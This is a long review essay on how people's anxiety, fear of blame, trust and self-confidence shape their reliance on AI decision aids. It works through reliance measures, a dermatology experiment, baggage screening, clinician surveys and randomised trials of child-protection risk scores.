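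A driving study avoids part of this problem because it measured anxiety before trust. In *Scared to Trust?*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) asked people how anxious they felt before their first drive with an automated system in a simulator. Those who felt more anxious trusted the system less after the drive. People with low self-esteem or little belief in their own abilities tended to be more anxious beforehand, which partly explained why they trusted the system less.

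This seems to contradict the advice experiments, where a loss of confidence led people to rely more on others, but the people in those experiments were anxious about something different. The students who watched a climbing accident had no reason to fear their adviser, so advice could reduce their uncertainty. For the drivers, the automated system was itself the source of uncertainty. An assessor may want help with a frightening case and also be uneasy about the AI aid. Some may then ask a colleague instead, while others may follow the aid's score because they trust their own judgement even less.

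Lower trust may not lead to better decisions. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users with low trust were the most likely to reject correct AI advice, while those with high trust were the most likely to accept wrong advice. Anxiety about technology could therefore lead assessors to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

People can also be wary of an aid without being anxious about technology. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, seafarers and nautical students looked at images of ships at risk of collision, wrote down what they would do, and then saw a simulated assistant's recommendation. Most were fairly comfortable with technology, but their typical answer to positive statements about trusting the assistant was 3 out of 5, the midpoint of the scale. Trust was about the same in simple and dense traffic, and did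 not differ significantly by age or experience at sea.

Their comments were mostly about how the assistant might affect other people. One thought it would give young officers "confidence in making the safest decision", while another feared that the officer on watch "would stop thinking by himself". Others worried about faulty sensors or interference with satellite navigation. These specific concerns about when the assistant could fail are more useful for safety than a general dislike of new technology, because a captain could act on them by checking the sensors.

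The study cannot show whether anxiety makes seafarers more careful. Jirak and colleagues do not report how anxiety and trust were related, and the assistant was always right, so participants had no mistakes to catch. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 100 did not finish it, and those who dislike technology may have been more likely to give up.

### When a risk estimate causes anxiety

An aid can also make people more anxious about the case itself. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied AI estimates of how easily someone could identify who wrote an anonymous post, based on the number of people who fit the details in it. About 170 million people in the United States are women, but only about 11 million of them play tennis. Each further detail, such as a town or an age, makes the writer easier to find.

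The researchers showed 44 Reddit users unfinished comic strips in which a character receives such an estimate before posting something sensitive. Each person wrote what might happen next in three strips. In 74 percent of the outcomes they described, the estimate made the character more aware of the risk. In 79 of the 132 stories, or 60 percent, the character avoided being identified. But participants also imagined characters who became distressed or censored themselves more than they needed to.

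Participants wrote about fictional people, so the stories show how they expected such a number to affect someone, not how often real users would become anxious. The characters were also judging a risk to themselves, while a supervisor judges a risk to someone else.

Still, the study suggests why some estimates might be more upsetting than others. Krsek and colleagues recommend explaining how the aid arrived at the number and suggesting ways to reduce the risk without losing the point of the post. People who see only a number learn that they are in danger but not what to do about it. A child-protection score can likewise raise a worker's concern about a family without indicating what to look for.

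### Fear of blame

Assessors may fear blame for using an aid at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite 2013 research by Victoria Shaffer and colleagues in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to avoid even an accurate aid.

Once an aid has given its answer, however, ignoring it can be riskier. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, members of the public judged an invented case in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or cancer. They sided with the patient more often if an AI system had detected the problem than if it had missed it too. The radiologist had made the same mistake either way, but when the AI had detected the problem, the patient's lawyer could point to a warning. A real jury would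 hear expert witnesses and argue about the verdict, but a radiologist who knew of the result might still decide that it is safer to agree with the AI.

The effect of blame on a decision can be written as a simple rule. Suppose an assessor cares only about avoiding blame and thinks there is a probability q that the aid is wrong. Let F be the blame for following a wrong aid, and O the blame for overriding a right one. The expected blame is qF for following the aid and (1 − q)O for overriding it, so the assessor will override only if:

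q > O / (O + F)

If overriding a right aid and following a wrong one attract equal blame, an assessor who only wants to avoid blame overrides the aid whenever they think it is more likely to be wrong than right. If overriding a right aid attracts three times as much blame, they override it only when they think it is more than 75 percent likely to be wrong, so they will follow a recommendation they think is 70 percent likely to be wrong. Real assessors also care about the child or the patient, which should move them back towards their honest judgement. But training people to spot errors will have little effect if they are afraid to act on them.

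People can also follow an aid to protect themselves from blame. Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. Judges were more likely to release defendants on lenient terms when the algorithm recommended it. Albright argues that the recommendation protects a judge's reputation if the defendant later commits a crime, because the judge can point to it. Such a judge may follow the recommendation without trusting it.

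A decision aid does not always protect its user from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A supervisor who has the formal right to override a score, but no time or information to check it, could end up in this position.

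The evidence for the idea comes mainly from accident histories, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors, although confusing automation had contributed. Such cases show that operators can be blamed for accidents that automation helped cause, but not how often this happens. They also don't show whether fear of blame changes what people decide beforehand, because they only concern blame after an accident.

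### Should agencies try to reduce anxiety?

Some of this research supports reducing anxiety. If anxious people cannot tell good advice from bad, a calmer assessor should be better at overseeing an aid. Pal and colleagues also recommend reducing AI anxiety, but their aim is to get more people to use AI, which is a good goal only if the AI deserves trust.

Building people's confidence may be more useful than calming them down. Brooks's thesis includes bargaining experiments, run with Schweitzer and without Gino, in which people chose when to leave a deal that was losing value. With average confidence in their negotiating skills, anxious people left after 14 seconds and neutral people after 24. When the researchers first raised people's confidence, both groups stayed about 28 seconds. The equivalent for assessors would be practice on cases with known outcomes, which could give them well-founded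 confidence.

The opposing view is that some unease keeps people alert. Gino and colleagues themselves cite research in which a little anxiety led people to prepare more thoroughly. Pressure to justify a decision may have a similar effect. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla expect it to make managers analyse information more critically. On this view, a supervisor who feels no worry about a low score may not question it.

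But making people suspicious does not necessarily make them better at finding mistakes. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images with advice from a simulated AI that became much less accurate for part of the experiment. Participants told to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions. They may have rejected more good advice without catching enough bad advice to make up for it. However, the instruction encouraged distrust, and the researchers did not measure anxiety.

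To find out which view is right, researchers would need to measure how well people discriminate between good and bad advice:

discernment = weight given to right advice − weight given to wrong advice

Assessors score 0 on discernment if they follow all of the aid's advice or reject all of it, and 1 if they rely on the aid only when it is right. If anxiety hinders judgement, discernment should fall as anxiety rises. But if a little unease helps, discernment should be highest among slightly anxious people, a pattern that a study comparing only calm and very anxious people would miss.

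The experiment would also need to vary the three sources of anxiety separately. Researchers could make the possible harm more serious for some assessors, give others an unfamiliar tool, and tell a third group that they must justify every override to a manager. A fourth group could have to justify every decision, including those that agreed with the aid. If the third group followed more wrong advice than the fourth, it would make more sense for the agency to change its rules about overrides than to try to calm the assessors.

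## Do trust and confidence predict how people rely on an aid?

People who trust an aid more tend to follow it more, but the link is weak when researchers compare individuals. More trusting people also follow more of the aid's mistakes. Confidence in one's own judgement usually reduces reliance on the aid, and it improves decisions only if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

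### How researchers measure reliance

The hiring and anxiety experiments used the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the aid's estimate as a fraction of the initial gap between them. A supervisor who moves from 40 to 55 percent after seeing an estimate of 70 has a weight of (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. The weight doesn't reflect who was right, and it becomes erratic when the person and the aid nearly agree. A supervisor who starts at 68 percent, sees 70 and finishes at 66 has a weight of −2/2 = −1, which looks like a strong rejection of the advice even though the supervisor's estimate moved only two points.

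Two newer measures, which Raees and Papangelis trace to 2023 work by Schemmer and colleagues, do depend on who was right. People answer once before they see the advice and once after. Researchers then look only at cases where either the person's first answer or the aid was right, but not both:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the right answer / times the aid was right and the person was at first wrong

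relative self-reliance = times the person kept the right answer / times the person was at first right and the aid was wrong

Suppose a worker decides 100 cases and at first disagrees with the aid in 30. The aid is right in 20 of those and the worker in 10. If the worker switches to the aid's answer in 12 of the 20, relative AI reliance is 60 percent. If the worker keeps the original answer in 7 of the 10, relative self-reliance is 70 percent. Switching has corrected 12 answers and spoiled 3, a net gain of 9.

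Neither percentage means much alone. Someone who always follows the aid scores 100 and 0, someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 100, and someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores about 50 and 50. Each pair adds up to 100, as it does for anyone who isn't telling good advice from bad. The worker's figures add up to 130, and the extra 30 points measure the worker's discernment. They are the difference between how often the worker switched when the aid was right (60 percent) and when it was wrong (30 percent).

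### What dermatologists did with an aid's advice

Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people with no special knowledge of the task. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) is therefore unusually valuable, because it reports an experiment with 223 dermatologists, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The researchers recruited most of them with a single email to members of a German professional association.

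Each dermatologist looked at 24 sets of images of skin lesions and moved a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malign"). They then saw a rating from a simulated AI system and could change their answer. They knew the aid was right about 80 percent of the time, but not that the researchers had made it wrong in exactly five randomly chosen cases. Answers from 41 to 60 always counted as wrong because they were too close to the middle.

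| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

The dermatologists were right in 63.9 percent of cases before they saw the aid's advice and 65.0 percent afterwards, while the aid alone was right in 79 percent. People using an aid are commonly less accurate than the aid alone. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites several studies in which this happened because people rejected good recommendations.

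When the dermatologists were wrong at first and the aid was right, they corrected their answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10 percent. When they were right at first and the aid was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 86 percent. People who rarely change their minds will keep most of their right answers, so the 86 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The dermatologists abandoned right answers at a higher rate (14 percent) than they corrected wrong ones (10 percent). Their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to about 96 percent, so by this measure they did no better than people who switch at random.

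Küper and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion, that the dermatologists could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, because the weight of advice was significantly higher when the aid was right. But the difference was tiny, as both averages round to 0.1.

The rule about middling answers may explain why the two measures disagree. A dermatologist who correctly rates a harmless lesion at 38 loses the point by moving to 41, while one who wrongly rates a cancer at 20 has to move past 60 to gain a point. It was therefore easier to lose a right answer than to gain one, and a dermatologist could move a long way towards good advice without affecting relative AI reliance.

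The table also shows the weakness of an older measure of over-reliance, which counts every case where the aid and the final answer were both wrong. That gives 625 of the 1,115 cases with bad advice, or 56 percent. But in 543 of them the dermatologist was already wrong before seeing the advice, and in only 82 did the dermatologist give up a right answer.

### Why trust helps and harms at once

The dermatologists also rated five statements about the aid, such as "I believe in the system", on a five-point scale. Trust explained 5.8 percent of the variance in the weight of advice. More trusting dermatologists had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, so they accepted more of the aid's corrections, both good and bad.

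The article puts the variance explained by trust at 24.1 percent for relative AI reliance and 21 percent for relative self-reliance. Both figures appear to be mistakes. When a model has one predictor, the share of variance follows from the test statistic F and, in this study, the published 222 degrees of freedom:

share of variance = F / (F + 222)

The published F values of 13.9 and 10.2 correspond to 5.9 and 4.4 percent of the variance. The square roots of those shares are 0.24 and 0.21, so the article probably printed correlations as percentages of variance. For the weight of advice, where F was 13.6, the same formula gives 5.8 percent, which matches the published figure.

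A correlation of 0.24 is too weak to predict an individual's reliance well. If trust and relative AI reliance both follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the more trusting of two randomly chosen dermatologists will have the higher relative AI reliance about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

General trust in the aid made the dermatologists more willing to move towards its rating, whether right or wrong, because they had little way of knowing which advice was wrong. They saw a rating with no explanation, and the researchers had chosen the errors without regard to difficulty.

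Whether that improves accuracy depends on how often each side is right when they disagree. Let A be the number of cases where only the aid is right and H the number where only the person is right. If extra trust raises switching by a in the first group and by h in the second, then:

change in right answers = aA − hH

The fitted slopes suggest that one more point of trust went with about 5 percentage points more correct switching and 7 points less self-reliance. With A at 1,384 and H at 569, that means roughly 69 correct answers gained and 40 lost, a net gain of 29, or about half a percentage point of accuracy over all 5,352 decisions. If the aid had been less accurate than the people using it, with A and H swapped, the same increase in trust would have gained 28 correct answers and lost 97.

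Even when the total number of correct answers rises, some patients are worse off. In the 40 lost answers, the dermatologist judged the lesion correctly before seeing the advice and incorrectly afterwards.

These slopes do not prove that trust caused the switching, because the dermatologists rated their trust only after using the aid. They also had no patient histories and could not examine the patients, which may have made them less or more willing to switch than they are in a clinic.

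Küper and colleagues measured one general form of perceived control, how far the dermatologists believed they could master technology, with statements such as "Even if I encounter resistance, I continue to work on technical problems". This belief predicted neither trust nor reliance, but the result does not rule out an effect of feeling in control of a particular aid.

### Strong links between averages, weak links between people

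Some studies report much higher correlations. In *Adjust for Trust*, trust correlated with the rate of switching to the AI's answer at 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task. It correlated with over-reliance at 0.50 to 0.78 and with under-reliance at −0.74 to −0.90.

These figures describe groups of decisions. The researchers grouped decisions by the user's most recent trust rating, calculated the switching rate for each rating, and correlated the rates with the ratings. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual decisions. Suppose people accept 30 percent of advice when their trust is low, 40 percent when it is medium and 50 percent when it is high, with equal numbers of decisions at each level. The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1, even though the correlation across individual decisions is only about 0.17.

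Both numbers are correct. The high one means that a large group with more trust will probably accept more advice than a large group with less, but the low one means that a manager cannot use a trust rating to identify which employee will follow the next bad recommendation.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed earlier research on how people's trust in automation correlates with their dependence on it, meaning how much they used it or acted on its advice. The average correlation across people was "quite low". In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

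Something similar seems to happen when an aid gets worse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then measured what they did. In that experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, reliance fell less than trust. One experiment is weak evidence, but its result fits the larger review. An agency that surveys its staff after a well-publicised error might find that trust has fallen sharply and wrongly assume that people have stopped following the aid.

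People may use an aid for reasons that have little to do with trust. In Patton's third experiment, participants looked for hostile ships and could choose whether to use automation. Their use of the automation depended partly on how demanding they found the task. An overworked screener may likewise accept a score because they have no time to check it.

An older experiment suggests that trust may matter less for experienced staff. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) asked certified airport screeners and students to look for guns and knives in X-ray images. Half of each group could use an aid that marked suspicious bags. The aid never missed a weapon, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object.

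| People with the aid | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.95 |
| Agreed when the aid reported a weapon | 76% | 58% |
| Agreed when the aid reported no weapon | 96% | 88% |
| Correlation of trust with agreement about a weapon | −0.06 | 0.56 |

Students and screeners hardly differed in trust, but screeners agreed with the aid considerably more. Trust predicted how often students, but not screeners, agreed with the aid that a bag contained a weapon. However, these correlations come from only 15 students and 12 screeners. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.12, so chance could explain it.

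Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm what they had already seen, while students used it as a guide. But the screeners may not have relied on it at all. They were much better than the students at finding weapons, so they would have agreed with most correct alarms even without looking at the aid. The study did not record a first answer for each image before showing the aid's advice, so relative AI reliance cannot be calculated and the two explanations cannot be separated.

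### Professionals trust an aid for some cases and not others

A single trust score also hides differences between cases. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at a hospital group in Atlanta about whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient. Most of the clinicians worked in intensive care or emergency medicine.

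| Patient | Clinicians who would trust the AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
| Getting worse, on a ward | 47% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |
| In the emergency department, without a clear diagnosis | 44% |

Trust was significantly higher for the stable patient than for the other three, among whom it did not differ significantly. Strong distrust rose from 2 percent for stable patients to 12 percent for those in intensive care.

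This caution is sensible if AI aids are less accurate for very sick patients, but if they are equally accurate, clinicians may be rejecting good advice where it could help most. The survey cannot show which is true because it was not about a specific aid with a known record of accuracy. Of the 57 clinicians, 35 had never used AI in their clinical work.

The seriousness of a case is also easy to confuse with its complexity. Darla and colleagues asked five of the clinicians to talk through the treatment of a man in septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were sceptical of AI for the routine opening steps, such as the first fluids and antibiotics, but more open to it for harder choices later, such as which drug to use to raise the patient's blood pressure. So clinicians may trust AI less when a patient is sicker and still want its help when they are unsure what to do, though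 with only five people this is no more than a possibility.

The clinicians rated imaginary cases, so their answers may differ from what they would do in practice. Fike and colleagues describe an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues in which high risk lowered people's stated trust in AI more than it lowered their reliance on it. A doctor who reports little trust in an AI aid for intensive care might still follow its advice there.

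In the dermatology experiment, more experienced dermatologists also trusted the aid less, followed it less and were less often misled by it, but they were not significantly more accurate. Accuracy rose from 63.5 to 64.3 percent among dermatologists with up to five years of experience, and from 64.1 to 65.2 percent among those with more. The more experienced group avoided some of the aid's errors but also missed some of its corrections, as lower trust would lead us to expect.

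Ohmoto, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, found a similar pattern among 55 people in Japan who assess children for autism, including psychologists, therapists, nurses and doctors. Each saw two short videos of a child drawing a triangle on a tablet, along with measurements of the child's pen movements and an AI system's verdict of "low risk" or "high risk". They then gave their own verdict and rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 7.

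People with ten more years of experience scored about half a point lower on trust than others of the same age with similar training and attitudes to AI. At the same level of experience, older participants were slightly more trusting, though not significantly so. Experience usually comes with age, and someone ten years older with ten more years of experience would be expected to score only about 0.2 points lower. Each extra year of required professional training was associated with a further 0.17 points less trust.

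Participants in Ohmoto and colleagues' study reported moderate trust in the AI but did not usually agree with it. Average trust was 3.84, close to the middle of the scale, and participants' verdicts matched the AI's in only 57 of 110 cases, about as many as expected by chance. The researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous cases. They did not ask for a verdict before showing the AI's, so it is unknown how often the AI changed someone's mind.

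### Does a human-like aid make a risk feel smaller?

If designers give an aid a name, a face and a friendly manner, people might trust it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested this with 1,256 people who asked a chatbot for investment advice. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's picture (a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer), name (David or a code) and writing style (warm or mechanical). Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

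The design features Reani and colleagues tested made the chatbot seem only slightly more human, with writing style mattering most. The features had no significant effect on trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that a human-like impression lowers perceived risk by increasing trust, but their experiment does not show that giving an aid a face or a friendly tone makes people trust it.

The conclusion rests on differences in how human the chatbot seemed to each participant. On the seven-point scales, each additional point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.218 points more trust in the chatbot's competence, and each additional point of that trust was associated with 0.320 points less perceived risk in its advice. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of −0.07 between human-likeness and perceived risk.

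But among people with equal trust in the chatbot's competence, those who found it more human saw more risk, by 0.154 points for each point of human-likeness. Adding the −0.07 link through trust gives a total of 0.084, so overall, people who found the chatbot more human thought its recommendation slightly riskier.

The two links roughly cancelled out among people who said they knew little about finance, but the link to higher risk was clearly stronger among those who said they knew a lot. Emotional trust, based on the chatbot's apparent warmth, did not lower perceived risk.

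These links are based on how people saw the chatbot, so they may reflect differences between the people. Someone with a favorable view of technology might rate a chatbot as both more human and more competent, whatever it looked like. The participants also invested no money, so the study measured how risky the advice seemed, not whether anyone followed it.

Perceived risk still matters in risk assessment because the sense of danger is part of the judgement. An assessor who trusts an aid's competence may find a low score reassuring and look less hard for reasons to doubt it. This study supports that worry only weakly, since trust in the chatbot's competence and perceived risk correlated at −0.12.

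### When should a confident person listen to the aid?

When people disagree with an aid, they have to weigh their trust in it against their confidence in their own judgement. In Patton's experiments, people whose trust in automation was higher relative to their self-confidence tended to use it more. A supervisor who rates the aid at 7 out of 10 but their own judgement at 9 may seldom follow it, while a colleague who trusts the aid less but is very unsure of their own judgement may follow it often.

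It is reasonable for people to compare their trust in an aid with their confidence in their own judgment. If a decision has only two possible answers and the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's, a person who disagrees with the aid should switch whenever its chance of being right is higher than their own. Suppose an aid is right 80 percent of the time and a worker has a 60 percent chance of being right about a particular case. The chance that the aid is right and the worker wrong is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. When they disagree, the probability that the aid is right is therefore 0.32 / 0.44, or 73 percent. If the worker has a 90 percent chance of being right, that probability falls to 31 percent.

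This works only if people know roughly how accurate they and the aid are. A worker who feels 90 percent sure but is right 60 percent of the time will reject the aid when it has a 73 percent chance of being right.

The dermatologists did have some of this self-knowledge. Those who were more confident in their first answers were more accurate and were better at keeping right answers when the aid was wrong. They were not significantly worse at accepting good corrections. Oversight needs this kind of confidence because it protects correct judgements without making people ignore good advice.

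But Küper and colleagues inferred confidence from the dermatologists' ratings instead of asking how sure they were, counting an answer as confident if the slider was in the outer fifth of the scale at either end. That definition partly produces the result. A dermatologist who correctly rates a lesion at 10 must move 31 points before the answer becomes wrong, while one who rates it at 38 must move only 3. Confident answers would have been reversed less often even if everyone had moved the same distance towards the aid.

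Küper and colleagues also found no sign that confidence changed the link between trust and reliance, though they had expected trust to matter more to people who were unsure of their first answer. Trust and confidence were each separately associated with reliance.

Laypeople seem to have less self-knowledge. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), people recruited online used a risk score to help them make predictions about defendants awaiting trial and about loan applicants. Across several ways of presenting the score, participants could not judge how accurate their own predictions or the algorithm's were. They also did not adjust their reliance to how well the algorithm performed.

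That is a more basic problem than having too much or too little trust. A person who misjudges both sides of the comparison cannot use it to decide when to switch, however carefully they think about each case. The participants were not judges or loan officers, who might do better. But many professionals would struggle to learn how accurate they are, because they never find out what would have happened if they had decided differently.

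In the autism study, confidence appeared to have the opposite effect. Participants who were surer of their own assessment trusted the AI more, by 0.3 points for every point of confidence. Ohmoto and colleagues suggest that people who feel certain may be more willing to accept an AI system's decision. A simpler explanation is that participants saw the AI's verdict before giving their own, so those who agreed with it had reason to feel surer of themselves and to think better of the AI. The published analysis does not separate participants who agreed with the AI from those who did not.

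If agreement does raise confidence, an aid could make people surer without making them more accurate. The evidence is mixed. In the baggage experiment, students with the aid became better at detecting weapons but were no more confident in their own ability than students without it (4.27 and 4.53 out of 10). Among screeners, the aid made no significant difference to detection or confidence. By contrast, the students in Zurich who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts became more confident and slightly less accurate.

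The timing of the question may explain some of the difference. Chavaillaz and colleagues asked people about their ability once, at the end of the session, while the Zurich researchers asked about the forecasts people had made with the advice in front of them. Someone can feel sure of an answer that an aid has supported and still doubt that they could have reached it alone. To find out whether its staff could manage without an aid, an agency would need to ask about their unaided judgement and test it on cases with the aid switched off.

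## What do professionals do with risk scores at work?

Child-protection workers and judges often decide against the risk scores they see. But in two randomised child-protection trials, some outcomes for children improved when staff could see a score. Researchers in this area have rarely asked staff whether they trusted the score or felt in control of the decision.

### Two trials in child protection

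Grimon and Mills tested the Colorado tool for 17 months from November 2020, in a trial covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Households were randomly assigned to have their scores either shown to or hidden from the team discussing them, and a household that came up again stayed in the same group. Using the tool was optional, but managers encouraged it, and teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

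The researchers followed the children through statewide hospital records. Doctors rarely record maltreatment as a diagnosis, so the researchers also counted other kinds of visit that tend to be more common among maltreated children. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
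|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six figures fell, but none of the falls is convincing alone. For injuries, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. An index combining all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For 11 percent of the children whose scores should have been available, workers tried to look but the system was down. Those children did no better than the group without scores, which is a useful check on the result.

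The teams investigated about as many families with the tool as without it, and in both groups a high score made an investigation hardly any more likely. This may be because the decision often depends on the new allegation. The agency had also already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

The score changed which families the teams chose to investigate. When a team closed a report without an investigation, the children came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen a score. No investigator visited either group of children, so the most likely explanation is that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe. When teams with the score did investigate, they found an injury in about 11 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for teams without it.

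In the second trial, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*) randomised 4,752 reports in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw a score beside the usual records for some of the cases. Access to the score led to more services and more foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk. Little changed for children at lower risk, and the agency received fewer later reports of maltreatment.

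Staff in Northampton did more for the children with the highest scores, but the Colorado teams did not. This may be because a Northampton supervisor could respond to a high score by arranging services, while a Colorado team had to decide whether a particular allegation justified an investigation.

Jason Baron told StateScoop, in *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, that a high score means the model predicts the child will be removed from home within two years. If seeing the score leads staff to remove more of these children, some predictions will come true because staff saw them. An agency that checks the tool against removals will then overestimate its accuracy.

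Later reports of maltreatment are a better but imperfect test. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family in the earlier reports, so reports could fall even if staff had removed the wrong children. In Colorado, later reports fell by only about 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

### What teams say when the score appears

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 team meetings in Douglas County, another part of Colorado with a similar tool. The teams discussed 207 reports, and some teams could see a risk score. Those teams had to discuss each report and reach a first decision before looking at the score.

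When the score matched the team's decision, the team moved on. One worker said that a low score "sounds about right". The researchers never heard anyone criticise a score that matched the team's decision, although such a score can also be wrong.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated people. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described middling scores as "useless". In Douglas County, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, and even those at 20 had only a 35 percent chance, so a middling score did not mean that removal was as likely as not. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams talked only about the score.

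When a score differed from their own judgment, teams usually looked for a fault in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to old history or to a single factor, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team closed a report that had a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns.

Some of these arguments were sound, since the tool does not use the new allegation. Others were guesses, and several workers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but the model did not use criminal records. All of them had attended a three-hour training session, though some admitted they had not read the materials.

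The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team changed its mind. In the other, the team had planned no new investigation of alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with that, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a single investigation. In both cases the team decided to do more for the child, and nobody dropped an investigation because of a low score.

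Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between scores and decisions across the reports, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. Based on its standard error, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about 60 percent lower to about 80 percent higher when the score is 10 points higher. The workers also knew researchers were recording them and had only recently started using the tool.

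In a larger study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found some of the same attention to extremes. They studied a county in the western United States where the screen shows each risk score with a colour, from green (very low) to red (very high). They compared reports scored just below and just above each colour change, which should be almost equally risky. Teams investigated more often when the colour changed from orange to red, but most of the other changes made no clear difference.

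Yet the tool's clearest effect in that county was on reports with low or medium scores, which teams investigated less often when they had the tool. Teams must therefore have been using at least some of the scores below red. This evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing morning teams, who could see scores, with afternoon teams, who couldn't. The researchers had no reliable time-of-day data from before the tool arrived, so they could not check whether morning and afternoon teams already made different decisions.

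The effect also faded over time, although teams consulted the tool more and more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either absorbed what they could learn from the tool or started to disregard it. An agency that tracked only how often staff opened the tool would have thought its influence was growing.

### How can a score help if it rarely changes anyone's mind?

The teams saw the score at different points, which may explain why the hospital results from the Colorado trial and the Douglas County transcripts seem to conflict. In Douglas County, teams had already reached a decision when they saw the score, so using it meant admitting that they might have been wrong. In the trial, teams saw the score before they discussed what to do, so it could influence their decision without anyone having to change their mind.

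Risk scores can help a team find more children in danger by changing what its members discuss. Suppose a team has 100 reports, can investigate 30, and would normally include 6 of the 10 children who are in serious danger. The scores prompt its members to ask who has custody and what has changed since the last report. They then drop two families they would have visited and add two they would have missed, which brings the total to 8 of the 10 children, still with 30 investigations. If the four families had similar scores, investigations are no more closely linked to scores than before. A researcher listening in would find that 96 of the 100 decisions were the same as they would have been without the scores.

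A few better decisions could be enough to explain the trial's results, because serious harm is rare. Grimon and Mills looked at the 1 percent of children with the worst hospital records. About 1.5 percent of children in the group without scores were among them, compared with about 0.6 percent in the group with scores, or roughly 9 fewer children in every 1,000. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the difference suggests that a tool could matter even if it changed only one or two decisions in a hundred.

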